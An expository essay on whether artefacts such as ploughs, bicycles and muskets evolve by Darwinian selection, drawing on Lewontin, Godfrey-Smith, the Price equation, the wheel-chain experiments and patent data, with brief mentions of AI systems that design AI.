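# Do Technologies Evolve by Selection? Artefacts, Their Makers and Artificial Intelligence

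## What it takes for anything to evolve by selection

The evolution of technology is the change of tools, machines and other artefacts over successive rounds of making. An artefact is anything that someone makes on purpose, including ploughs, stone axes, software and trained AI models. Writers have compared machines with evolving species since the 1860s, when the English author Samuel Butler did so within a few years of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Biologists, archaeologists, economists and philosophers have argued ever since about how literally to take the comparison. The question has recently become practical too, because AI systems now help to design other AI systems.

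In *The industrial evolution*, the physicist Ziman (1996) asked readers to look at the bicycles in a technology museum, the stone axes in an archaeological museum and the fossil horses in a natural history museum. Each display is a series, ordered in time, in which neighbouring objects resemble each other and the form changes slowly. The horses form a series because later horses descend from earlier ones and because some horses left more foals than others. The bicycles might form a series for a similar reason, or because engineers studied last year's machine and worked out how to improve it. The engineers' work need not involve anything like natural selection, but the display would look much the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires a definition of selection that does not presuppose animals and plants.

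### Lewontin's conditions

Most discussions start from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Darwin's scheme, according to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, comes down to three principles:

1. Members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

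Fitness here means the rate at which something leaves descendants, not its health or strength. As long as the three conditions hold, the make-up of the population will change.

Evolution by selection does not require genes. Heredity here means only a correlation between parents and offspring, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the correlation came about through chromosomes, the rest of the cell or culture. Darwin himself did not know how inheritance worked. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

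Things need not be alive to evolve by selection. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying mistakes produced variants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that slows RNA copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The molecules were not alive, but they showed variation, heredity and a difference in fitness.

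This logic applies to many kinds of things, but that is no evidence that selection is at work in any particular case. In the same article, Lewontin complained that biologists readily accepted selection among molecules, populations and whole communities with almost no direct verification. His complaint also applies to claims that technologies such as bicycles evolve by selection.

Philosophers have since found the 1970 wording slightly too strict, because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains that only the trait needs to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. He summarises evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation that causes its members to reproduce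 at different rates and that their offspring inherit.

The word "causes" excludes traits that spread by luck or only because they accompany a useful trait. Suppose the smith with the best iron happens to paint his plough handles red. Farmers order more of his ploughs and red handles multiply, but this is not selection for redness, because the colour did not cause the orders. The word "rates" means that the speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that always split into exactly two, one type more quickly than the other. If the quick type takes a day and the slow type two days, every individual has the same number of offspring, but the quick type takes over because it grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow type by only about 1.41. A plough that workshops copy every season has the same advantage over one that they copy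 every second season.

Godfrey-Smith's summary does not require variation to arise at random, though some authors insist on this. He grants that selection may explain less when variation already leans towards improvement. He also draws no deep line between natural and artificial selection, since preference and choice play a large part in many cases that biologists call natural. The theory can therefore still apply to ploughs when an inventor alters one because she expects it to work better, or when a farmer picks the better of two at market.

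### Replicators and universal Darwinism

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British biologist Richard Dawkins based the general theory instead on replicators, things whose structure recurs in copies of them. Genes are the standard example. He proposed the meme, a unit of culture such as a tune or a catchphrase, as another, but memes have attracted many critics. Dawkins described organisms as vehicles for replicators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull preferred the term interactor, meaning anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

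In his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins argued that Darwinian selection is the only known process that could in principle produce complex adaptations, and that life anywhere in the universe must have come about through it. Others have since extended the phrase to applications of Darwin's scheme to economies, science and culture. The American theorist George Price had earlier proposed a single model for chemical, sociological and genetical selection in *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript from about 1971 that was published twenty years after his death (Price 1995).

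Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution does not need replicators. Replication suggests an absolute standard of faithful copying, but selection requires only that offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble random members of the parents' generation. Sexual reproduction is not replication, since no child is a copy of either parent. A village smith whose copies are always a centimetre out still satisfies the heredity condition if his copies of deep ploughs tend to cut deeper than his copies of shallow ones.

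Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe four nested frames. The widest covers any population of varied items whose frequencies may change. The second covers populations whose present make-up depends largely on their past make-up, the third those that show variation, heredity and fitness differences, and the fourth those in which heredity works by replication. All four have some claim to be called Darwinian, and people who disagree about whether technology "evolves" often have different frames in mind.

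A well-known curve from the study of innovation fits only the widest frame. New products usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. As Houkes (2012) notes in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a popular model derives this S-shape from two groups of consumers, innovators who adopt early and imitators who follow them. Like Darwin's theory, the model bases its explanation on differences between individuals. But it includes no generations of products and no differences in fitness, so it does not involve selection.

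### Three claims about artefacts

"Ploughs evolve" can mean quite different things, depending on which population one counts.

The claim that technologies evolve by selection can mean that artefacts are effects of their makers' genes, as a beaver's dam is an effect of beaver genes. Dawkins calls such effects the extended phenotype. On this reading, the makers are the population that evolves. They inherit through DNA and succeed by having children, and a plough matters only insofar as it changes how many children its owners raise.

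The claim that technologies evolve by selection can mean that ideas and designs evolve culturally. The population then consists of pieces of know-how, which people pass on through teaching, imitation and drawings. A design succeeds when more people learn it.

Or it can mean that artefacts form evolving lineages of their own. A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants, so on this reading a plough's parent is an earlier plough, and a plough succeeds by giving rise to more ploughs.

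Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another. A behaviour can spread among learners even if it leaves them with fewer children. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that if the people whom others imitate in industrial societies have fewer children because of their careers, imitation will spread behaviour that lowers the number of births. He mentions this as a possible explanation for small families. A similar conflict can occur inside a single organism. Lewontin described a mould in which a mutant particle outbreeds the normal one within the cells, although any mould that carries only the mutant dies.

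The cultural claim and the lineage claim are easier to confuse. Nettle illustrates the difference with song. If the individuals that evolve are singers, they inherit songs from other singers. If the individuals are performances of songs, each descended from earlier performances, people inherit nothing; they are the songs' environment, and their tastes are selection pressures. Anyone who says both that humans have a second system of inheritance and that songs themselves evolve has changed which population they are describing partway through the argument.

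In an exchange in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a couple who have their genomes read into a computer. A program combines the genomes as sperm and egg would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed with Dennett that the baby would be the couple's, because structure in the parents leads, however indirectly, to similar structure in the child. They still disagreed about whether this makes inheritance a transfer of information. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, a smith who measures an old plough and forges another like it has made the old plough's offspring, even if no material passes from one to the other.

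The standard is harder to apply when a plan comes between one artefact and the next. Ziman observes that someone could build a working penny-farthing today from only an old photograph or a patent specification. We could call the new machine a descendant of the Victorian ones, with the photograph as a dormant stage, or say that the design survived and the machines died out. Both descriptions fit the facts. Ancestors also have to be countable. Nettle argues that if every song owes a little to almost every earlier song, and to films and street noise as well, it is no longer useful to talk of ancestors and nobody can measure fitness.

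### The Price equation

Suppose that ploughs have identifiable parents, and that the average plough cuts deeper this year than last. Some of the change may come from farmers ordering more of the deep designs, and some from smiths altering the ploughs they copy. In the early 1970s, George Price found a formula that separates the two. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) describes one term as the change in frequencies with the measurements held constant, and the other as the change in the measurements.

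The derivation takes a few lines. In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, let $q_i$ be the share of type $i$ in the old population, $z_i$ its measurement (here, depth of cut) and $w_i$ its fitness (here, the number of copies per plough). A bar stands for the population average, so that $\bar{z}=\sum q_i z_i$ and $\bar{w}=\sum q_i w_i$. Now let $q_i'$ be the fraction of the new population that descends from type $i$, whatever those descendants look like. It follows that

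$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}.$$

Let $z_i'$ be the average measurement among the descendants of type $i$. The total change in the average is then

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i .$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ leaves the total as it was and lets us regroup it:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\sum (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\sum q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

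Substituting the expression for $q_i'$ into the selection term gives $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$, the covariance of fitness and trait divided by average fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The selection term is therefore positive when deeper ploughs leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when depth and copying are not associated overall.

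For example, ploughs might come in three designs that cut 10, 12 and 14 cm deep. Smiths copy each plough of the two shallower designs once and each plough of the deepest design twice, and farmers then scrap the old ploughs.

| Depth of cut | Old share | Copies per plough | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 / 1.2 = 0.417 |
| 12 cm | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 / 1.2 = 0.250 |
| 14 cm | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 / 1.2 = 0.333 |

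Average depth at the start is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 14 = 11.4 cm, and average fitness is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. With exact copying, the new shares give an average depth of 11.83 cm, so selection has added 0.43 cm. The covariance gives the same figure. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 14.2, and the product of the two averages is 1.2 × 11.4 = 13.68. The difference, 0.52, is the covariance, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.2 gives 0.43.

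If the smiths also make every copy cut half a centimetre deeper than its model, the transmission term is 0.5 cm and the total change is 0.93 cm, of which selection accounts for 46%. If they instead make every copy cut half a centimetre shallower, the average depth falls by 0.07 cm despite selection for depth. Someone who saw only the ploughs, and not the order books, would conclude that farmers had come to prefer shallow ones.

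Nettle makes this point with simulated singers. Each of 20 generations has 1,000 singers, who each learn from five predecessors, and the trait is how unpredictable their songs are. In one version, learners prefer singers with simple songs and on average reproduce what they hear. In another, they choose teachers at random but simplify the songs a little through forgetting. In a further version, they prefer singers with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs grow simpler anyway. The curves of declining complexity look almost identical, although selection causes the decline in the first case, is absent in the second and opposes the decline in the last. A steady trend in the body shape of fish is good evidence of selection, because the copying of DNA usually has no preferred direction and the transmission term is close to zero. Smiths and singers do change what they copy in preferred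 directions, so a museum row of ever better ploughs does not establish selection unless someone has counted how often each plough was copied as well as measured its depth.

The equation also explains how Lewontin's conditions can all hold while nothing changes. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring and wealth is heritable, but children tend to be poorer than their parents, and the next generation has exactly the same spread of wealth as the last. With Godfrey-Smith's numbers, selection adds 0.11 units to average wealth and transmission takes 0.11 away.

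Critics have called the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent, and Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield wrote that it fools people into thinking they have built a model. Frank, who had himself called it a mathematical tautology, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more revealing form. Both sides have a point about the ploughs. The split between 0.43 and 0.5 cm is information about what happened that the total doesn't show. But next year's change depends on next year's orders, which the equation doesn't predict, and a positive covariance could come from the smith's red paint as easily as from a preference for depth. A forecast needs assumptions about why some designs leave more copies and how makers alter them. *A mathematical theory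 of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation first and then adds such assumptions for AI systems whose changes from one generation to the next are strongly directed.

### More Darwinian and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions give a yes-or-no answer, which Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaces with a matter of degree. He calls any collection of things that meets the bare conditions a Darwinian population, and places these populations in a "Darwinian space", a diagram whose axes are features that a population can have to different degrees. Familiar cases of adaptive evolution are in one corner, where all the values are high, and marginal cases lie at various distances from it. His list of features is open-ended, but three of them matter most.

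Fidelity of heredity, or $H$, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. When it is very low, bad copying destroys improvements faster than they accumulate. Smoothness of the fitness landscape, or $C$ for continuity, is the extent to which small changes in a thing make small differences to its success. Where the landscape is rugged, a population gets stuck on a mediocre design because every path to a better one leads through versions that fail. The last feature, $S$, is how far success depends on a thing's intrinsic traits rather than its circumstances. Burian (2010) illustrates it with twins. Lightning kills one before he can reproduce, while the other has many children. Nothing in the twins accounts for this difference, and a population in which most differences in success are of this kind drifts.

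With these scales, people can disagree usefully about artefacts. A plough's depth of cut probably scores well on smoothness, since cutting a centimetre deeper makes the plough only slightly better or worse. The raw text of computer programs must score very badly because, as Harris remarks, nearly all possible programs would crash or get stuck in an endless loop. A plough that sells because its maker lives beside the only good road scores low on $S$, however well it cuts. So a workshop's blades could form a strongly Darwinian population even if its handles were barely Darwinian.

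Dennett, in Dennett and colleagues, welcomes these spaces but wants at least two more dimensions, both closely relevant to artefacts. One runs from copying that passes on material to copying that passes on only form, and the other runs from success by multiplying to success by lasting. A stone bridge that stands for a thousand years leaves no offspring in that time, but it outlasts a hundred generations of carts.

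Populations can also move through the space. Godfrey-Smith calls movement away from the Darwinian corner "de-Darwinizing", and his main example is the animal body. The ancestors of our cells were free-living organisms that competed with one another. Body cells still divide, vary and inherit, but whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends almost entirely on whether it lies in the line that produces eggs and sperm, which is a matter of location rather than merit. Competition among the other cells stays low except in cancer. Something similar would happen to muskets if a government ordered every workshop to make one approved pattern in fixed numbers. Workshops would still copy muskets, perhaps more faithfully than before, but a gunsmith's improvement would no longer lead to more muskets like his.

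## Where new designs come from

Variation in technology comes mainly from copying error, tinkering, recombination of existing parts and deliberate design. A gunsmith making a musket to an approved pattern may misread a measurement, file the lock thinner to see what happens, add a sight he has seen on a crossbow, or work out why earlier barrels burst and design one that should not. Many artefacts result from more than one of these sources.

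These sources differ in how much the maker's expectations guide the change. Variation is directed when people make changes because they expect improvements, as with the redesigned barrel. It is blind when the changes are no more likely to be improvements than random changes would be, as with the misread measurement. Tinkering lies in between, because even a gunsmith who is only trying things out leaves alone the parts he believes are right.

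Selection uses up variety, so a craft needs a steady supply of it. Houkes notes that without imitation errors and some individual inventiveness, variation in cultural traits would quickly disappear. Errors can also change a tradition in a direction that nobody intended. According to *Culture without copying or selection*, some altered forms are more likely than others to arise when people reproduce what they have learned, and these need not be more useful. For example, the songs of Nettle's forgetful singers grew simpler without anyone wanting them to.

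### Campbell's argument for blindness

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all discovery rests on blind variation and selective retention. The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of preserving the ones that pass. He reasoned that someone who already knows which change will work is not discovering anything, so discovery requires trying things without being able to foresee which will succeed.

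A search can be blind in this sense without being random. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind because its path does not depend on where the ships are. Campbell also accepted that people take short cuts, as when an engineer tests a bridge by calculation instead of building it. He regarded these short cuts as products of earlier trial and error, and he thought that trial and error also goes on in the engineer's head, where most ideas fail without anyone else seeing them.

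The argument shows that inventors cannot know everything in advance, but not that their guesses are no better than chance. An engineer who knows that cracks tend to start at sharp corners will round the corners of a new part. This may not save the part, but it has a good chance of working. People may have first learned about corners through many blind failures, but that doesn't make her attempt blind. It seems better to treat blindness as a matter of degree and ask how likely a guess is to succeed.

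### Descent and combination

The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every new artefact, even one that looks like a clean break, descends from earlier ones. The physicist Joseph Henry's early electric motor had a rocking beam like that of a steam engine. Barbed wire imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers had planted to keep cattle in.

Houkes finds this weak as an explanatory theory. In his view, it only rejects the idea that great men make technology, which no historian of technology now holds. Basalla's examples, like a row of ploughs in a museum, are evidence of descent, but they don't show whether selection occurred.

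In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that the most radical inventions arise when people combine existing technologies, often to put some natural effect to use. He and Wolfgang Polak had written in an earlier paper that "new technologies are never created from nothing." Arthur thought that descent by small changes could not account for the most radical inventions, because no series of adjustments to a piston engine produces a jet engine. A jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, each with its own history, and can itself become a part of something larger.

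If Arthur is right, artefacts have many parents. Ziman gives the example of a computer chip, which draws on chemistry, physics, mathematics and several kinds of engineering, and says that its pedigree would look more like a neural net than a family tree. Having many parents makes an artefact's ancestors harder to count, but mixed ancestry also occurs in biology, where bacteria pick up genes from unrelated species.

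### Combination in the patent record

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) measured how common combination is in United States patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label every patent with one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for the use of certain superconductors in measuring and testing. The study treats a code as a building block and a set of codes as a combination. If five patents have the code sets A, AB, AB, CDE and E, where each letter is one code, the record contains five codes but four combinations, because the second AB repeats the first.

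Seventy-seven percent of the patents carry at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Across almost the whole record, about 60% of patents combined technologies in a new way and 40% reused an existing combination.

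If any patent codes could be combined, 161,000 of them would give about 13 billion pairs and some 700 trillion sets of three. Inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and they have not chosen them at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that random search would repeat a combination about once in 10,000 tries, far below the observed reuse rate of 40%. Inventors also tend to combine related things. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one broad class of technology. That share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then returned to about half. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a major invention, has 20 of its 24 codes in the same class.

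These figures support Arthur's view that combination is common, although the 40% reuse and the many combinations of close relatives fit equally well with Basalla's view that new designs depart modestly from existing ones. Examiners draw up the codes, and the Patent Office relabels old patents whenever it adds one, so the scarcity of new building blocks after 1870 may partly reflect how examiners classify inventions. The data also provide little evidence about foresight, because engineers would avoid most combinations whether they understood their materials, stuck to what they had learned at college, or worked in an industry locked into an early design.

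### The wheel experiment

A patent records what an inventor put together, but not how well the inventor understood it. In 2019 the French scientist Maxime Derex and his colleagues published an experiment that measured improvement and understanding separately. As Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports, they gave university students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds.

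The wheel's speed depends on two things. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to set spinning, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains achieved more than 70% of the possible improvement. Understanding did not improve, and the average test score was about four and a half out of ten in both the first and fifth generations.

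In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Many of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited a partial theory explored fewer kinds of wheel.

The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin, who admired the experiment, pointed out that the students did not tinker at random. They avoided settings that would have hurt both acceleration and speed, so the result does not prove that blind tinkering is enough. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, reply that they never claimed reasoning plays no role. They claim that a technology can improve without its makers' understanding improving too. This could be true even if every student had decent intuitions about wheels from the start.

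Even the narrower claim is in dispute. The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that each question offered "no difference" as one of three answers, and that this answer was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often would have lost about a third of their marks. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

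Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the wheel-pair test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also marked participants' written theories from 0 to 4 for correctness, and these marks rose over the first four generations and were higher for people who built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. But everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory, so the marks may have risen partly because people reused good wording, not because they understood more.

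The wheels improved in all three versions. The findings on participants' understanding differ, and the answer seems to depend heavily on how understanding is tested. None of the versions shows much about where new kinds of machine come from, since participants could only move four weights. Högberg and colleagues make this criticism themselves, adding that people set the weights through a computer and that some were surprised to discover a real wheel in front of them. Making something from scratch may rely more heavily on reasoning. In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* credits reasoning about cause and effect with helping beginners plan and build their first baskets, and helping people who worked alone improve theirs.

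### The objection from foresight

Many people think comparisons between technology and Darwinian evolution fail because inventors look ahead. Ziman calls this the most serious disanalogy. Inventors learn from experiments, picture a device before they build it, and deliberately pass on their improvements. He calls such factors "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Darwin's theory was remarkable because it explained good design without a designer. Ploughs and muskets have designers, so selection may seem to have nothing left to explain.

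One reply is that breeders have aims as well. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with domestic animals and plants, and nobody denies that pigeon fanciers changed their birds by selection. Selection can therefore involve a purpose, as it does when a farmer picks the better of two ploughs. But a traditional breeder has to wait for variants to appear before choosing among them, so the comparison doesn't cover the smith who redesigned one of the ploughs.

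A better reply is that foresight is fallible. Ziman accepts that memories of past failures and images of future devices narrow what inventors try, but he thinks they still leave a vast range of variants that might or might not work. Industrial laboratories therefore use theoretical analysis, computer simulations and practical tests to select among preliminary designs before the market does. A product that seems to come from one person's foresight may have been selected from many designs.

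Even foresight that is often wrong can account for much of the improvement in a design, and the Price equation can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a smith makes ten altered copies of a plough, each of which cuts either 1 cm deeper or 1 cm shallower than the original. Farmers keep only the deeper ones, and the smith then copies those in equal numbers. The average depth ends up 1 cm greater whatever the smith knows, but his knowledge affects how much of that gain is due to his foresight and how much to the farmers' selection.

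| Alterations that deepen the cut | Average change from the smith's alterations | Further change from the farmers' choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (a mistaken theory) | −0.4 cm | +1.4 cm | +1 cm |
| 5 of 10 (blind) | 0 cm | +1.0 cm | +1 cm |
| 8 of 10 (fallible foresight) | +0.6 cm | +0.4 cm | +1 cm |
| 10 of 10 (perfect foresight) | +1.0 cm | 0 cm | +1 cm |

A smith whose guesses are usually right wastes less iron, but his designs can still evolve by selection. The role of selection shrinks gradually as his guesses improve. The same analysis would apply to a drug company, or to an AI system that proposes its own modifications. So makers' ability to guess what will work does not prove that technology cannot evolve by selection.

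It does succeed against the common inference that cumulative improvement must be the result of selection. The bottom row of the table shows real improvement, repeatable year after year, without selection. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) discusses models of this process, which cultural evolutionists call guided variation. People learn a practice from someone at random, improve it by their own trial and error or reasoning, and pass on the improved version. If they all change it in the same direction, the population soon converges on the form they favour, although no one has chosen between existing versions.

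Acerbi and Mesoudi also identify an observable difference between choosing among existing designs and improving them. Choice can change a technology only if the designs vary. If all the ploughs in a village are identical, farmers' choices will change nothing, but smiths who understand ploughs could still improve every one.

Selection and transformation can be hard to tell apart in real cases, even with good records. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin discusses his own study of portraits, which found that sitters increasingly looked straight at the viewer. Painters may have copied direct-gazing portraits more often than others, which would be selection among portraits. Or each painter may have adopted an older painter's style and made the gaze a little more direct, which would be transformation by painters. His data fit both explanations, as Acerbi and Mesoudi had pointed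 out.

The wheel experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Each student in a chain, except the last, had exactly one successor, so if we treat the students as the population, there are no differences in fitness and all of the improvement counts as transmission. But students tried several wheel settings and could abandon the slow ones, so there is plenty of selection if we treat the settings as the population.

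## How designs are passed on

A better plough does a village lasting good only if somebody can make another when it wears out. The next smith may get the design from the old plough itself, a set of instructions, a skill, or only an idea.

Suppose an old smith makes a plough with a curved blade that turns the soil over. The blade also has a slight twist, because his anvil is chipped. Four younger smiths then make ploughs. Anna borrows the old plough, measures it and forges one to match, including the twist. Ben works from a drawing that the old man made years ago. His blade has no twist, but his beam is too short because the drawing shows it that way. Clara was the old man's apprentice, and she knows how hot the iron should be and where to strike it. She can make the plough and also a scythe, which he never made. David, who lives three valleys away, has heard from a traveller that a curved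 blade turns the soil, and he works out the rest himself.

All four ploughs look like descendants of the old one, but Anna inherited the form of an object, Ben a set of instructions, Clara a skill and David an idea. Each way of passing on a design transmits different mistakes and can be cut off by different accidents. If the old smith had died before he trained anyone, Clara could not have learned his skill, even if a dozen of his ploughs had survived.

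Most makers use several of these sources at once. In *Prolegomena to a Future Robot History*, Vaccari and Barnet (2009) contrast this with the way an animal carries its genes in its own cells. The knowledge needed to build a machine lies outside the machine, spread across many people, places and disciplines.

### Do artefacts have offspring?

Fitness is a rate of reproduction, so anyone who claims that ploughs evolve by selection needs a way to count a plough's offspring. The philosopher Lewens doubts that this is possible for many modern artefacts (*Organisms and Artifacts*, 2004). *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre, 2015) sets out Lewens's argument in detail, starting with stone tools, where counting is fairly easy. People copy good tools and throw away poor ones. As long as they copy fairly faithfully, the good type becomes more common, and it makes sense to talk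 about its fitness.

Mass production is different because last year's televisions and this year's have a common cause, the company that designed and built them, and the old sets did not produce the new ones. The engineers no doubt learned from last year's model, but nobody can say which new sets are the offspring of a particular old one.

Lewens suggests that people who want an evolutionary model of technology could settle for sorting. In a sorting process, items vary and some are more likely than others to survive a test, but nothing reproduces. Waves, for example, sort pebbles along a beach by size. Wouters, in a review of Lewens's book, gives the example of chemists who look for new drugs by running millions of randomly generated molecules through a series of tests. The molecules that pass may be very useful, but they leave no descendants that could be improved in another round.

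Even so, Lewens does not deny that artefacts evolve. He accepts that they can have fitness, if we don't require each item to have identifiable offspring. He objects that evolutionary theory has to become very abstract to cover artefacts, and then explains and predicts little about any particular technology.

He also doubts that the same kind of thing always serves as the gene in technology. A simple test for a replicator is to change its structure and see whether the change appears in the next generation. A dent in the old plough will appear in Anna's copy but not in Ben's, while a changed figure in the drawing will affect only Ben's. MacIntyre imagines a 3D printer that can design, print and assemble further printers like itself. A scratch on its casing would presumably not appear in the copies, but a change to its design file would.

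These results count more against the search for a single cultural gene than against the idea that artefacts evolve, because selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents, whatever causes the resemblance. Counting is also less of a problem if we count designs instead of individual products. A new television design may well be an edited copy of last year's design file, which gives it an identifiable parent, though it may have many others.

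### Memes

The theory of memes avoids this problem by locating reproduction in minds rather than artefacts. The British psychologist Susan Blackmore developed Dawkins's suggestion in *The Meme Machine* (1999), where she defined a meme as whatever people pass on by imitation. On this view, the idea of a curved blade spreads from smith to smith, and ploughs are its effects. Blackmore also distinguished copying a product, as Anna does, from copying the instructions for it, as Ben does. Copying instructions protects a design better, because mistakes made in building one plough are not copied into the next.

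Critics reply that nobody can observe a meme as biologists can observe a gene. Claidière and colleagues use a folktale to make a more specific objection. People who hear the tale form a memory of it, and people who remember it tell it again. In a simplified version, everyone who knows the tale tells it to six listeners, and a listener has to hear it five times before remembering it properly. Each memory then leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new memories, so the tale spreads.

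One person's memory is linked to another's only through tellings, which differ from one another, and each listener puts a version together from several of them. Memories have nothing comparable to the germline, the line of reproductive cells that connects the genes of one generation of animals to those of the next. This counts against the view of some writers that the memories are the real memes and the tellings are only their effects.

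People often do not copy ideas at all. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she cannot observe its meaning. She has to work out from a few examples that the word applies to terriers and all other dogs but not to cats. David's plough came about in much the same way. He heard one sentence and built the rest from what he knew about iron and soil.

### Inheritance without replicators

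MacIntyre wants to defend technological evolution against Lewens, but without using memes, which he rejects. He draws on theorists such as Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. They argue that a population can preserve and improve a design even when individuals copy it badly. As Houkes explains, they do not try to show that cultural transmission resembles genetic replication. Learners may blend what they take from several people, so traits need not be discrete.

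Blending several models can make up for poor copying. Suppose the right depth for a plough is 12 cm and each smith typically misses it by 2 cm either way. An apprentice who copies a single plough inherits its whole error, but one who averages four smiths' ploughs will typically be only 1 cm out, because some of the errors cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of ploughs averaged. Alternatively, all the apprentices may copy the same respected smith, so that other smiths' mistakes are not passed on. Claidière and colleagues accept that either habit can keep a tradition stable even if individuals copy inaccurately.

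Averaging also dilutes improvements. If one smith in four discovers how to cut 2 cm deeper, an apprentice who averages all four gains only 0.5 cm. Improvements build up only if learners give more weight to successful makers, and this preference selects among designs.

Houkes describes how arrowheads could evolve. People reproduce them through manufacture, use and repair, making small changes by accident or on purpose. Some changes make the arrowheads worse, while others improve them or suit them to a new use. Over many generations the arrowheads become more refined and more varied, though no single maker planned the result.

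The theory's supporters often point to explorers who lacked local know-how. Robert Burke set out to cross the Australian desert in 1860 with advanced technology and spent a long time there, but neither saved his expedition. Aboriginal Australians lived in the same country using inherited knowledge. Such cases are good evidence that inherited know-how matters and that clever people cannot quickly replace it. They are weaker evidence that selection produced the know-how, since people could also have built it up by guided variation.

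In later work, Lewens argued that the theory's models explain how a population changes by adding up the effects of many individuals' learning, whether or not cultural items evolve by natural selection. Houkes thinks this reading is too modest. The theory is supposed to explain how people acquired tools that no individual could have invented, and he thinks selection among the tools themselves may be part of the answer. He admits that the existing models had not yet shown this.

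### Instructions as code

*Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness* (Korth, 2025) revives the comparison with genes in a more concrete form than memes. Korth proposes that a tool is a phenotype, the observable form of an organism, and that the instructions for building it are the code. These instructions are a sequence of movements, such as heating, striking and turning iron. In each cycle a maker carries out the sequence, people use the tool and judge how well it works, and the maker passes on the instructions, perhaps with changes.

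This arrangement answers Lewens's worry about offspring, because the instructions have descendants even if the tools do not. Korth illustrates this with Dennett's example of Polynesian canoes. Builders copied the designs of canoes that came back from dangerous voyages. The builders of bad canoes drowned, and their faulty instructions disappeared with them.

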